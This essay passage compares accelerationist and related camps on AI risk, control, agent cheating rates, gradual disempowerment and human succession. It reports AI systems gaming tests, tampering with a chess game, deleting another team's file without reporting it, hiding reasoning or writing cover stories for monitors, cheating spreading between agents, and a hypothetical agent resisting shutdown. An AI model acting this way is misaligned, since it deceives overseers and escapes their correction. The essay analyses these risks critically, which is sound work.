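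Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were set back often enough, one of those standoffs would presumably end in nuclear war.

New technology might also keep making the world more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that people will pay more for safety as they get richer, because another holiday adds less to their lives and they value staying alive more. The yearly risk could therefore rise and then fall, as pollution has in some countries as they became rich. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

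In the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a critic of an early draft objected that rivalry can prevent growing wealth from making people more cautious. A country that fears conquest will spend money on dangerous weapons however rich it is. The same is true of AI companies that are afraid to fall behind.

The result also applies only if every relevant technology speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools and policies improve on a fixed timetable, so accelerating other technology can turn a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. They accept that speeding up vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering viruses may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. This is close to what Buterin wants, and it does not justify accelerating AI while biological defences and alignment research continue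 at their old pace.

Hurrying also may not reduce the danger from misaligned superintelligence. A nuclear arsenal is dangerous every year it exists. Building the first superintelligence may instead be dangerous mainly at the time, like an experiment that could go wrong, and running the experiment in 2028 rather than 2035 doesn't make it safer. *Strategy* (2026) quotes a later version of the economists' paper on this point. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, speeding up changes only the date of any catastrophe. If running more experiments at once makes each one riskier, faster growth raises the risk from experiments.

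Even so, the revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. Stopping growth altogether leaves the existing dangers in place. But the safest rate could still be lower than the present one.

The best case for hurrying with AI in particular is that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and the combined risk from other future technologies, such as engineered viruses, at about 8%. The total risk is about 17% if people face the other dangers before AI, but 10% if AI comes first and then removes them. Hurrying would be worthwhile unless it raised the risk from AI above 17%, which it might do by leaving less time for alignment research.

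That comparison is between building superintelligence now and waiting until all the other dangers have passed, which could take a century. Amodei is asking for a delay of a year or two. If the 8% were spread evenly over 100 years, a two-year delay would add about 0.16 percentage points of risk from other technologies. With the risk from AI at 10%, alignment research would offset that if it removed a fiftieth of the AI risk during the delay.

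## Expecting superintelligence while dismissing its risks

An aligned superintelligence might protect people from engineered viruses and much else, but somebody has to align it first. Some accelerationists expect AI of that power and think the work is hardly necessary. They seem to hold three claims at once:

1. AI will surpass people at nearly everything.
2. It will stay under human control.
3. Keeping it there will take no special effort.

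Any two of these three claims are compatible: AI will surpass everyone, people will make little effort to control it, and they will stay in control. If AI turns out to be a modest tool, people may well control it without much trouble. If it surpasses everyone, they might keep control by working hard at it, or make no effort and lose control. Someone can hold all three claims without contradiction but needs a further argument, because people seldom control anyone more capable than themselves without effort. A retired teacher can hand her savings to a fund manager who understands money far better than she does. She is fairly safe because he is watched by auditors, regulators and courts that also understand money. If he could outwit all of them, she would need some other reason to trust him.

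Andreessen comes close to asserting all three claims in his June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He writes that AI can improve on anything people do with their natural intelligence, and he looks forward to cures for all diseases and travel between the stars. He also writes that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", and that companies should build it as fast and aggressively as they can. His firm evidently still supports the argument, since in January 2026 it re-released a podcast episode about the essay, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023).

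Much of Andreessen's essay describes AI as a tool for people, with an assistant for every scientist, artist and general, so a defender could say that he doesn't promise machines that surpass them. But he also imagines AI replacing all existing human labour, with new jobs following, and comments, "We should be so lucky." That labour includes supervising AI, which would be one of the hardest jobs there is if AI became "the control layer for everything in the world", as he expects.

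### Goals without life

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", a mistake about what kind of thing AI is. He argues that animals have goals because evolution shaped them to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code. In his view, AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and it won't come to life any more than a toaster will.

He is partly right. Evolution gave animals hunger, fear and rivalry because ancestors without them left fewer offspring, and language models have no such ancestry. Anyone who expects AI to resent its makers, as robots do in films, is probably confusing software with an animal.

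But a system can pursue a goal without being alive, as a guided missile does when it turns to follow its target. For safety purposes, a system pursues a goal if it picks actions that bring some result closer and picks different ones when circumstances change.

An AI agent does this in a loop. Someone gives it a task, and the model produces an action, such as a command to a computer. The surrounding software carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop continues until the agent finishes or someone stops it. Neither the loop nor the model's training requires it to be alive or to feel anything. Training by trial and error makes the actions that scored well more likely, whether or not the engineers wanted them, as with the programming assistant that learned to rewrite its tests.

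*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to beat a chess program that was too strong for it. The model never won a fair game, but it tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. Unlike a jammed toaster, it looked for another way to complete its task. It didn't need a desire for glory or a fear of defeat to do this, because it had been told to win and only tampering worked.

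Something like self-preservation can arise in the same way. Suppose a shipping company tells an agent to keep deliveries on time all winter. If someone switches it off in January, deliveries will run late, and an agent that plans well can predict this without fearing death. Unless its training has given it a stronger reason to accept being switched off, a good plan might include making itself harder to switch off.

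Alan Jacobs noticed in his margin notes that Andreessen calls the AI tutor "infinitely compassionate" a few pages before saying that AI wants nothing. Andreessen could reasonably answer that compassion is shorthand for how the tutor behaves. But "goal" can be shorthand for behaviour too, and the harm an agent does is the same whether or not it really wanted anything. An admirer of Andreessen's, in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, singled out the sentence about AI not being alive for its "questionable assumptions and illogical conclusions".

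Andreessen also complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis. Nobody can safely test whether AI would kill everyone, but by late 2026 several groups had tested a milder hypothesis, that capable agents sometimes pursue their tasks in ways their users did not intend.

### AI as normal technology

One way to be consistent is to stop expecting superintelligence. The best defence of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because companies have to turn models into useful products and other organisations then have to change how they work. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, incoherent.

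Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without aligning it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that this doesn't "seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthrough. Many of the limits on what an AI can do lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, an agent that handles a company's payments might become far cleverer and still be unable to move $10 million if the bank requires two employees' signatures. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect controlling AI to fill a growing share of people's working lives.

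Some evidence supports them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the first half of 2026, includes many cases of agents overreaching or deceiving people, but none in which an agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. Routine monitoring could have caught every case if anyone had applied it. That summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions online during safety tests. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, called this a growing problem of control. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, responded by seeking a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. The incidents do not refute their view, since a control can fail simply because nobody used it properly. But if leading AI companies fail to use controls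 properly, hospitals and port authorities probably will too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about AI's abilities has held up less well. They thought there were relatively few real-world intellectual tasks in which AI could far outperform people, as it does in chess. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude in 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that they predict slow effects even if abilities advance quickly, so a breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. That is consistent, but it means they mainly deny that AI's power will leap, and people have to withhold that power from it.

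People may not want to stay in control of AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points to an interview in which Narayanan appears to describe chief executives leaving most or all of their big decisions to AI. An executive who approves every recommendation because she can't tell good ones from bad has only formal control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. It still opposes slowing down, at least for defensive technology, while adversaries speed up.

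Of the six camps, market techno-optimists have the most reason to answer this objection by saying that AI is a normal technology, as Andreessen does when he compares it to a toaster. The answer also suits people in the abundance movement who see AI as one more thing to build. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, treats whether AI is normal as the fundamental question.

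However, a techno-optimist who makes this argument has to scale back the promised benefits along with the risks. If hospitals, laws and habits hold back AI's benefits for decades, then interstellar travel is a long way off and a few months' delay in frontier AI development will make little difference to patients, which removes much of the case for hurrying.

### Alignment as an easy problem

All three claims could be true if alignment were so easy that developers achieved it in the normal course of building a working product. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, made the best case for this in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%.

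Belrose and Pope argue that AI is easier to influence than people are. Parents, teachers and police cannot read or edit the brains they try to influence, yet most people turn out fairly decent. Developers can read every parameter in a model, and training adjusts each one to make approved behaviour more likely. Developers can also copy the model and test it in thousands of invented situations. Belrose and Pope expect a model to learn ordinary human values early, because its training text is full of them and they are simpler than advanced skills. The model would then have decent values before it was clever enough to plot against anyone.

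This is a serious argument, and a natural one for e/acc supporters and open-weight advocates who expect very capable AI but want people to stay in charge. Its main weakness is that people can read a model's parameters without understanding them, just as someone can read out every letter of a book in a language she doesn't know. Training also strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, including cheating that the graders missed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

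Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity problems with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some problems by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one.

### How often agents cheat

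On 1 December 2026 the safety start-up Gray Swan published the best comparison so far, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its cheating test puts AI agents through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. Cheating includes fooling the scoring system, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

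| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The model at the bottom cheated nearly 80 times as often as the one at the top, a gap too large for chance to explain. Small differences mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

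Optimists can take encouragement from this. Some of the most capable models on the market cheat least, so greater ability does not have to bring worse behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between versions. Competition may also help, because a company choosing an agent to run its accounts can now look up which ones cheat.

The same spread counts against the claim that no special effort is needed. If good behaviour came automatically with ability, companies that train large models in broadly similar ways should get similar results. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that something those companies do makes a difference. Differences in the models' size or intended uses may explain part of the gap. But a buyer who assumed that any modern AI would behave well could end up with one that cheats in half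 its runs, and customers can only punish cheating that somebody detects.

Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that handled a million such tasks a day would cheat 8,000 times a day. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that the harm could grow even if the rate stayed constant, because more capable models could cheat in more damaging ways that are harder to detect. If the rate fell to a tenth but each instance did a hundred times as much damage, total harm would increase tenfold.

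A good score on one test may not carry over to another. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer, tested with its protective filters switched off, took unauthorised actions more often than older OpenAI models. The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives the gloomy reading of Gray Swan's results. That reading fits the lowest-ranked models better than the highest-ranked ones, whose good behaviour may or may not last when the stakes rise.

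### What staff at the leading companies fear

Gray Swan tested released models. On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe to release. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

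The sources gave two main reasons. Models trained by trial and error get better at gaming their rewards as they become more capable. The most advanced ones have also begun to hide their reasoning, or to write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This makes a low measured cheating rate less reassuring. If a model cheats in 10% of runs and graders catch nine cases in ten, its measured cheating rate is 9%. If a cleverer model cheats in 20% of runs and graders catch one case in ten, its measured rate is 2%, and it looks much safer.

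Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff at these companies, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. Talk of frighteningly powerful models can also excite investors. But Anthropic had just gone public, and employees who own shares seem to have little to gain by saying that the company cannot safely sell its best work.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Both companies concede that control takes effort, as do the insiders who call the problem fixable, because a fixable problem still needs people to work on it. Anyone who thinks alignment will take care of itself has to explain why people at the two companies with the best scores disagree.

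### AIs that check one another

Another way to keep all three claims is to argue that no single AI needs to be trustworthy if many competing AIs watch each other, much as rival newspapers expose each other's mistakes. Verdon holds the broadest version of this view, since he already regards market competition as a kind of intelligence. Open-weight advocates depend on it too. Andreessen applies it to misuse, arguing that the abilities that make AI dangerous in a criminal's hands also make it powerful for defence.

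If ten AI monitors each miss one cheat in five and fail independently, all ten will miss the same cheat only about once in 10 million times. But if they share a blind spot because they learned from similar text or from each other, all ten could miss the same one cheat in five.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread between AI agents. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents saw that a teammate had cheated and got away with it, 94% of them cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

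Vaid's agents were teammates who could build on each other's work. Rivals rewarded for exposing each other might do better, and a company that wanted reliable monitors could keep them from seeing the cheats others had tried. But designing those rewards and keeping the monitors apart would again take special effort.

A balance of power among AIs might not protect people either. In the 1880s the European powers kept each other in check well enough to avoid war with one another while they divided up most of Africa. AIs that could not defeat one another might likewise reach agreements at humanity's expense.

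Many people can use AI and still all depend on the same one. In November 2025 Andreessen called AI "hyperdemocratizing" because some 600 million people were using it. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* replied that wide use is what would give the people who control AI so much influence. If all 600 million relied on one company's model, they would have no other AI to check it against.

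### Admitting the effort or giving up control

Buterin and Crawford avoid the inconsistency by accepting that keeping powerful AI under control will take work. Supporters of defensive acceleration and many people in progress studies can therefore expect a great deal from AI without assuming it will be safe. They disagree about how much work is needed and whether there is time for it.

Successionists, of whom Shiller is the most careful, instead drop the claim about human control and face the objections about consent and consciousness. The founders of e/acc partly share this position, which makes them more consistent on this point than Andreessen.

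Even successionists need alignment research if they care what replaces us. Faggella wants a worthy successor, but developers cannot make an AI worthy unless they can influence what it pursues.

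## What each camp says about human survival

Most people who argue about AI want humanity to survive, but they can mean three different things by it. They may want the species to last, so that there are still people in a thousand years. They may want the people alive today to go on living, and AI could either kill those people or cure their diseases. Or they may want humans to stay in control of their future. A policy can protect one of these and sacrifice the others.

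Four imagined futures help to separate them:

- **Peaceful succession:** conscious AIs replace humans over several centuries, and nobody dies early.
- **Empty succession:** the same thing happens, but the AIs feel nothing.
- **Comfort without control:** humans live well, and AI makes every important decision.
- **Merger:** humans join their minds to machines until nobody can say where the human part ends.

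| Future | The species | People now living | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful succession | Ends | Live out their lives | Ends |
| Empty succession | Ends | Live out their lives | Ends |
| Comfort without control | Survives | Survive | Ends |
| Merger | Depends on who counts as human | Survive in an altered form | Survives if the human part still matters |
| For comparison, a century without advanced AI | Survives, barring other disasters | Nearly all die of old age | Survives |

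Delaying AI by a century looks terrible in Bostrom's 2026 calculations because they count only people alive today. Someone who cared only about the species could accept the same delay without much regret.

The rows for peaceful and empty succession are identical, so anyone who prefers one to the other must care about something besides human survival, namely whether anyone exists to enjoy the future.

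### Successors with and without feelings

Successionists and the founders of e/acc accept peaceful succession. Shiller's version would protect everyone now living and let the species end.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found a similar attitude in San Francisco. She quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that calls humanity "a bootloader", after the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Elon Musk once quarrelled with Larry Page over digital minds taking over, but he now also calls humanity a "biological bootloader" and describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as humanity's success. The comparison leaves out that people, unlike bootloaders, have plans of their own.

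Andreessen wants 50 billion humans and expects them to remain masters of their technology, so succession by AI would defeat his purpose even if nobody suffered. Crawford judges technology by how well it serves human life, which also counts against succession. Klein and Thompson's *Abundance* assumes that the people who need houses and electricity will still exist. LeCun, Howard and the companies behind the July letter on open weights argue about which people should control AI, without addressing whether an AI could deserve the future more than people do.

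Buterin told 80,000 Hours that AI might be like the printing press and other inventions, or like the much rarer cases in which a more powerful species replaced a weaker one, often unkindly. He wants to preserve human agency, so he could accept successors to humanity only if people themselves became those successors.

Hardly anyone defends empty succession, and Faggella and Shiller both argue only for conscious successors. The researcher at Faggella's symposium who would settle for AIs that carried on something of the human spirit came closest to defending it. But a library also carries on something of the human spirit, and few people would think that preserving one made up for the loss of humanity.

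In e/acc's founding notes, Verdon, writing as beff, refers to "the light of consciousness/intelligence", as if the two always occurred together. He expects conscious minds to outcompete "zombies", so his camp predicts that unconscious machines won't replace humanity. But it has no way to count that outcome as a loss if it does happen, because Verdon's later measure of progress multiplies energy by intelligence and would give an unconscious civilisation the same score as a conscious one with equal energy and intelligence.

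Buterin fears that competition would favour the zombies, minds that feel nothing. He takes the worry from *The Age of Em*, economist Robin Hanson's book about an economy of uploaded human minds. These minds copy themselves until each earns barely enough to pay for the computing power it runs on. If a feeling mind then cost $1.00 an hour to run and an unfeeling one did the same work for $0.95, the feeling mind could not earn enough to keep running. Buterin and beff both expect competition to decide which kind of mind prevails, but neither has evidence about which would be cheaper.

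### How people could lose control without a fight

Comfort without control could arrive even if no AI ever attacked anyone or disobeyed its owner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures shape everyone's future. At present they give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people because they can't run without them.
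3. As AI takes over labour and thinking, institutions need people less, and both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing laws and opinions.
6. Eventually people cannot command resources or influence events, and may even struggle to feed themselves.

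Every society so far has needed its people, so this need is easy to overlook. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need educated workers, which the paper gives as one of the reasons South Korea and Taiwan became democracies.

A general strike would soon ruin a government that raises 80% of its revenue by taxing workers. If taxes on AI companies supplied 95% of its revenue instead, and machines ran the ports and power stations, a strike by everyone else would cost the government 5% of its revenue, and it could wait for the strike to end.

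People might be slow to object to losing influence because they could be getting richer. Labour now receives about 60% of American output. If the economy grew 120-fold while workers' income doubled, their share would fall to 1%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. Absolute disempowerment would follow if AI companies outbid people for land and energy. People's comfort would therefore be precarious, because without control they could not restore it if they lost it.

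An obvious objection is that people would notice and could still vote to tax AI, reserve some jobs for humans, or forbid officials to leave certain decisions to a machine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which voters might interrupt.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that every defence relies on an institution under the same pressure. A law to protect jobs has to pass a legislature, and the companies that would profit from blocking it have more money each year to influence legislators and the public. This shows that resistance would get harder with time, but not that it would fail. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil income, but it was one before it found the oil and it still needs nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so it can't show what happens when a state needs nobody.

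If the reply is even partly right, people should act while governments still depend on them. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, recommends tracking AI's influence, regulating it, making it easier for people to organise, and learning how to steer civilisation as a whole. The last is closer to a research programme than a policy, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

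### Whether comfort is enough

Andreessen would dislike this future, since he thinks a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". But Kulveit and colleagues expect it to result from the same market competition that he relies on to prevent it. If a bank takes two days to approve a loan because its staff check every loan its AI approves, most customers will choose a rival whose AI answers in a minute. The same pressure could remove the human managers and governors Crawford expects to supervise AI.

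Open-weight advocates would object to depending on a few companies, but open weights don't stop people from depending on AI. A thousand farmers could each own a copy of an open model, free of any company's control, and still leave every farming decision to it because those who didn't would go bankrupt. Buterin's *d/acc* makes the same criticism of decentralised acceleration in general.

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that people in such a world would be like pets. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was less troubled. As a child, Wiblin had not understood what the adults were doing, but they kept him safe and he enjoyed himself, and he could imagine living that way again. Buterin answered that many people who make tens of millions of dollars keep working when they could retire. Wiblin suspected that such people get most of the attention, while many others are happy with a quiet family life. Buterin accepted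 that preferences differ.

A child's comfort is a doubtful comparison, though, because children grow up to make their own decisions, and the adults in this future would never be put in charge. A child also has some protection from relatives, teachers and courts if her parents mistreat her. If AI ran all of those institutions too, the adults would have nobody else to turn to.

Sutton is more willing to give up control over the distant future. He told Patel that humans shouldn't feel entitled to a good position just because they were here first, and that they have far more control over their families and their own goals than over the universe. This is sensible advice for someone worried about the distant future, but it is less useful on the question of human survival, because even ordinary family decisions, such as where to bring up a child, depend on who controls the land, the schools and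 the jobs.

The most open defenders of comfort without control, which they call handover, are people concerned with AI safety rather than accelerationists. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander's view that, if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. She asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, and where the rest of humanity would give its consent. Alexander's position depends mostly on people being right that the AI is aligned. Such an AI might look after them better than any government has, but they could not take the decision back if they were wrong.

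### Merging with machines

Buterin expects superintelligence to run the world because it will be so much more capable than anyone else. If people want to keep their agency, he reasons, the superintelligence has to be partly human. *d/acc* describes a path in three stages:

1. Developers build AI as tools that respond to their users, not as highly autonomous agents.
2. People exchange information with AI more quickly and directly through virtual reality, sensors that read electrical signals from muscles, and eventually brain-computer interfaces, which connect a computer to the brain.
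3. Humans and machines become so closely joined that the superintelligence is a combination of both.

He believes this could avoid extinction, totalitarian rule and life as a pet, but he would explore perhaps ten paths at once because he may be wrong about the details.

Wiblin told him that merging with AI was a false hope, because dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, well before interfaces good enough to merge with it. He also compared the human in such a merger to a bird built into a plane to do some of the flying, which would only slow the plane down. Companies and countries that adopted AI to keep up with their rivals would have the same reason to drop the human part later.

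A simple calculation supports him. If a human still does a tenth of the work at today's speed and a machine does the rest 1,000 times faster, the pair becomes only about 10 times faster, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for the human. A competitor that gave the machine all the work would be about 100 times as fast as the pair.

Buterin replied that intelligence differs from flight. Engineers can specify exactly what a plane should do, whereas success in society depends on politics, deception and detecting deception, which humans have evolved to do well. He added that developers already build AI around humans, since they train it on text and video that people made. But that shows only that AI needed to learn from people, and it may not need them once it has learned. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually remove the human part, even if it was useful at first.

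Wiblin concluded that merged minds would last only if people could ban purely artificial ones, and he doubted that they could. Such a ban would need the kind of worldwide enforcement that Buterin is reluctant to create. People who declined to merge would also lose control, unless those who merged chose to share it.

The other camps are less committed to merging humans with AI. Andreessen likes AI that augments human intelligence, but this could mean no more than a good assistant. Verdon accepts merging, though beff calls treating human enhancement as the only moral path "awfully anthropocentric". Sutton counts rule by augmented humans as one form of succession, so a merger could satisfy both him and Buterin, though they would disagree about whether humanity had survived.

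### The answers side by side

In this table, "implied" means the position follows from the camp's other commitments, and "no shared position" means the camp's best-known arguments don't settle the question.

| Camp | Peaceful succession | Empty succession | Comfort without control | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationism | Accepts | Predicts it won't happen | No shared position; Verdon hopes for symbiosis | Accepts, as one path among several |
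| Market techno-optimism | Opposes (implied) | Opposes (implied) | Opposes, but expects markets to prevent it | No shared position |
| Progress studies and abundance | Crawford opposes (implied); no shared position on abundance | The same | Crawford expects people to stay in charge; Teslo objects to handover | No shared position |
| Defensive acceleration | Opposes (implied) | Fears it | Opposes | Favours |
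| Open-weight advocacy | No shared position | No shared position | Opposes dependence on a few companies | No shared position |
| Successionism | Accepts or welcomes | Mostly rejects | Sutton leans towards accepting it | Sutton counts it as succession |

The deepest disagreement is between Shiller and Andreessen over peaceful succession. Even if they agreed on every fact, including that the successors were happier than humans and that nobody had suffered, Shiller would call the result good, but it would lack the 50 billion people Andreessen hoped for. No experiment could settle this, because they disagree about whether humans are valuable in themselves or for what their minds contain.

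Neither Andreessen nor Buterin wants people to become pets or zoo animals, but they disagree about the effects of competition. Andreessen expects it to keep AI working for people, while Buterin thinks it rewards whoever hands the most decisions to machines. This disagreement is factual, so evidence could help resolve it. If companies that required human approval for major decisions kept losing business to companies that didn't, Andreessen would have to explain why the same thing would not happen to governments.

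### What Americans tell pollsters

Wiblin suggested that political polling might show whether people would mind a comfortable life without influence. In November 2026, *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reported a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, which asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as successes. Of those surveyed, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. A world without work appealed to 20% and put off 65%, and the rest were unsure.

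These answers support Buterin's view over Wiblin's, although someone who rejects a world without work may fear poverty rather than a loss of influence. The survey also found that 72% opposed legal rights for AI, which counts against the hope that people will voluntarily hand over control to conscious machines.

An earlier and larger survey, in Blue Rose Research's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), asked 8,559 people in online panels whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be "mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people". 17% said beneficial and 69% said harmful. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticized another Blue Rose report on AI as a Democratic Party messaging document, because the last slide identified the rhetoric that most increased support for Democrats.

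Other pollsters have also found widespread worry:

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* | 1,509 US adults, July and August 2025 | How concerned are you about "AI dominating humans"? | 69% at least somewhat concerned; 25% not at all |
| Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* | 3,008 registered US voters, May and June 2026 | Is it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI? (paraphrased) | 27% said likely |
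| Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) | US adults, published September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? (paraphrased) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The gap between 27% and 73% comes mostly from wording. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance would not call it likely but could reasonably be very concerned. Verasight also offered three answers for different degrees of concern and only one for no concern, which may have raised its total.

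Concern about AI doesn't necessarily decide votes. Only 6% of voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters in the poll thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves.

Buterin's informal polls suggest that some technology enthusiasts care about control too. In *My techno-optimism*, he describes asking people on three platforms whether they would prefer a very dangerous technology to be monopolised or delayed by ten years. He offered three possible monopolists, and an overwhelming majority preferred the delay in every case.
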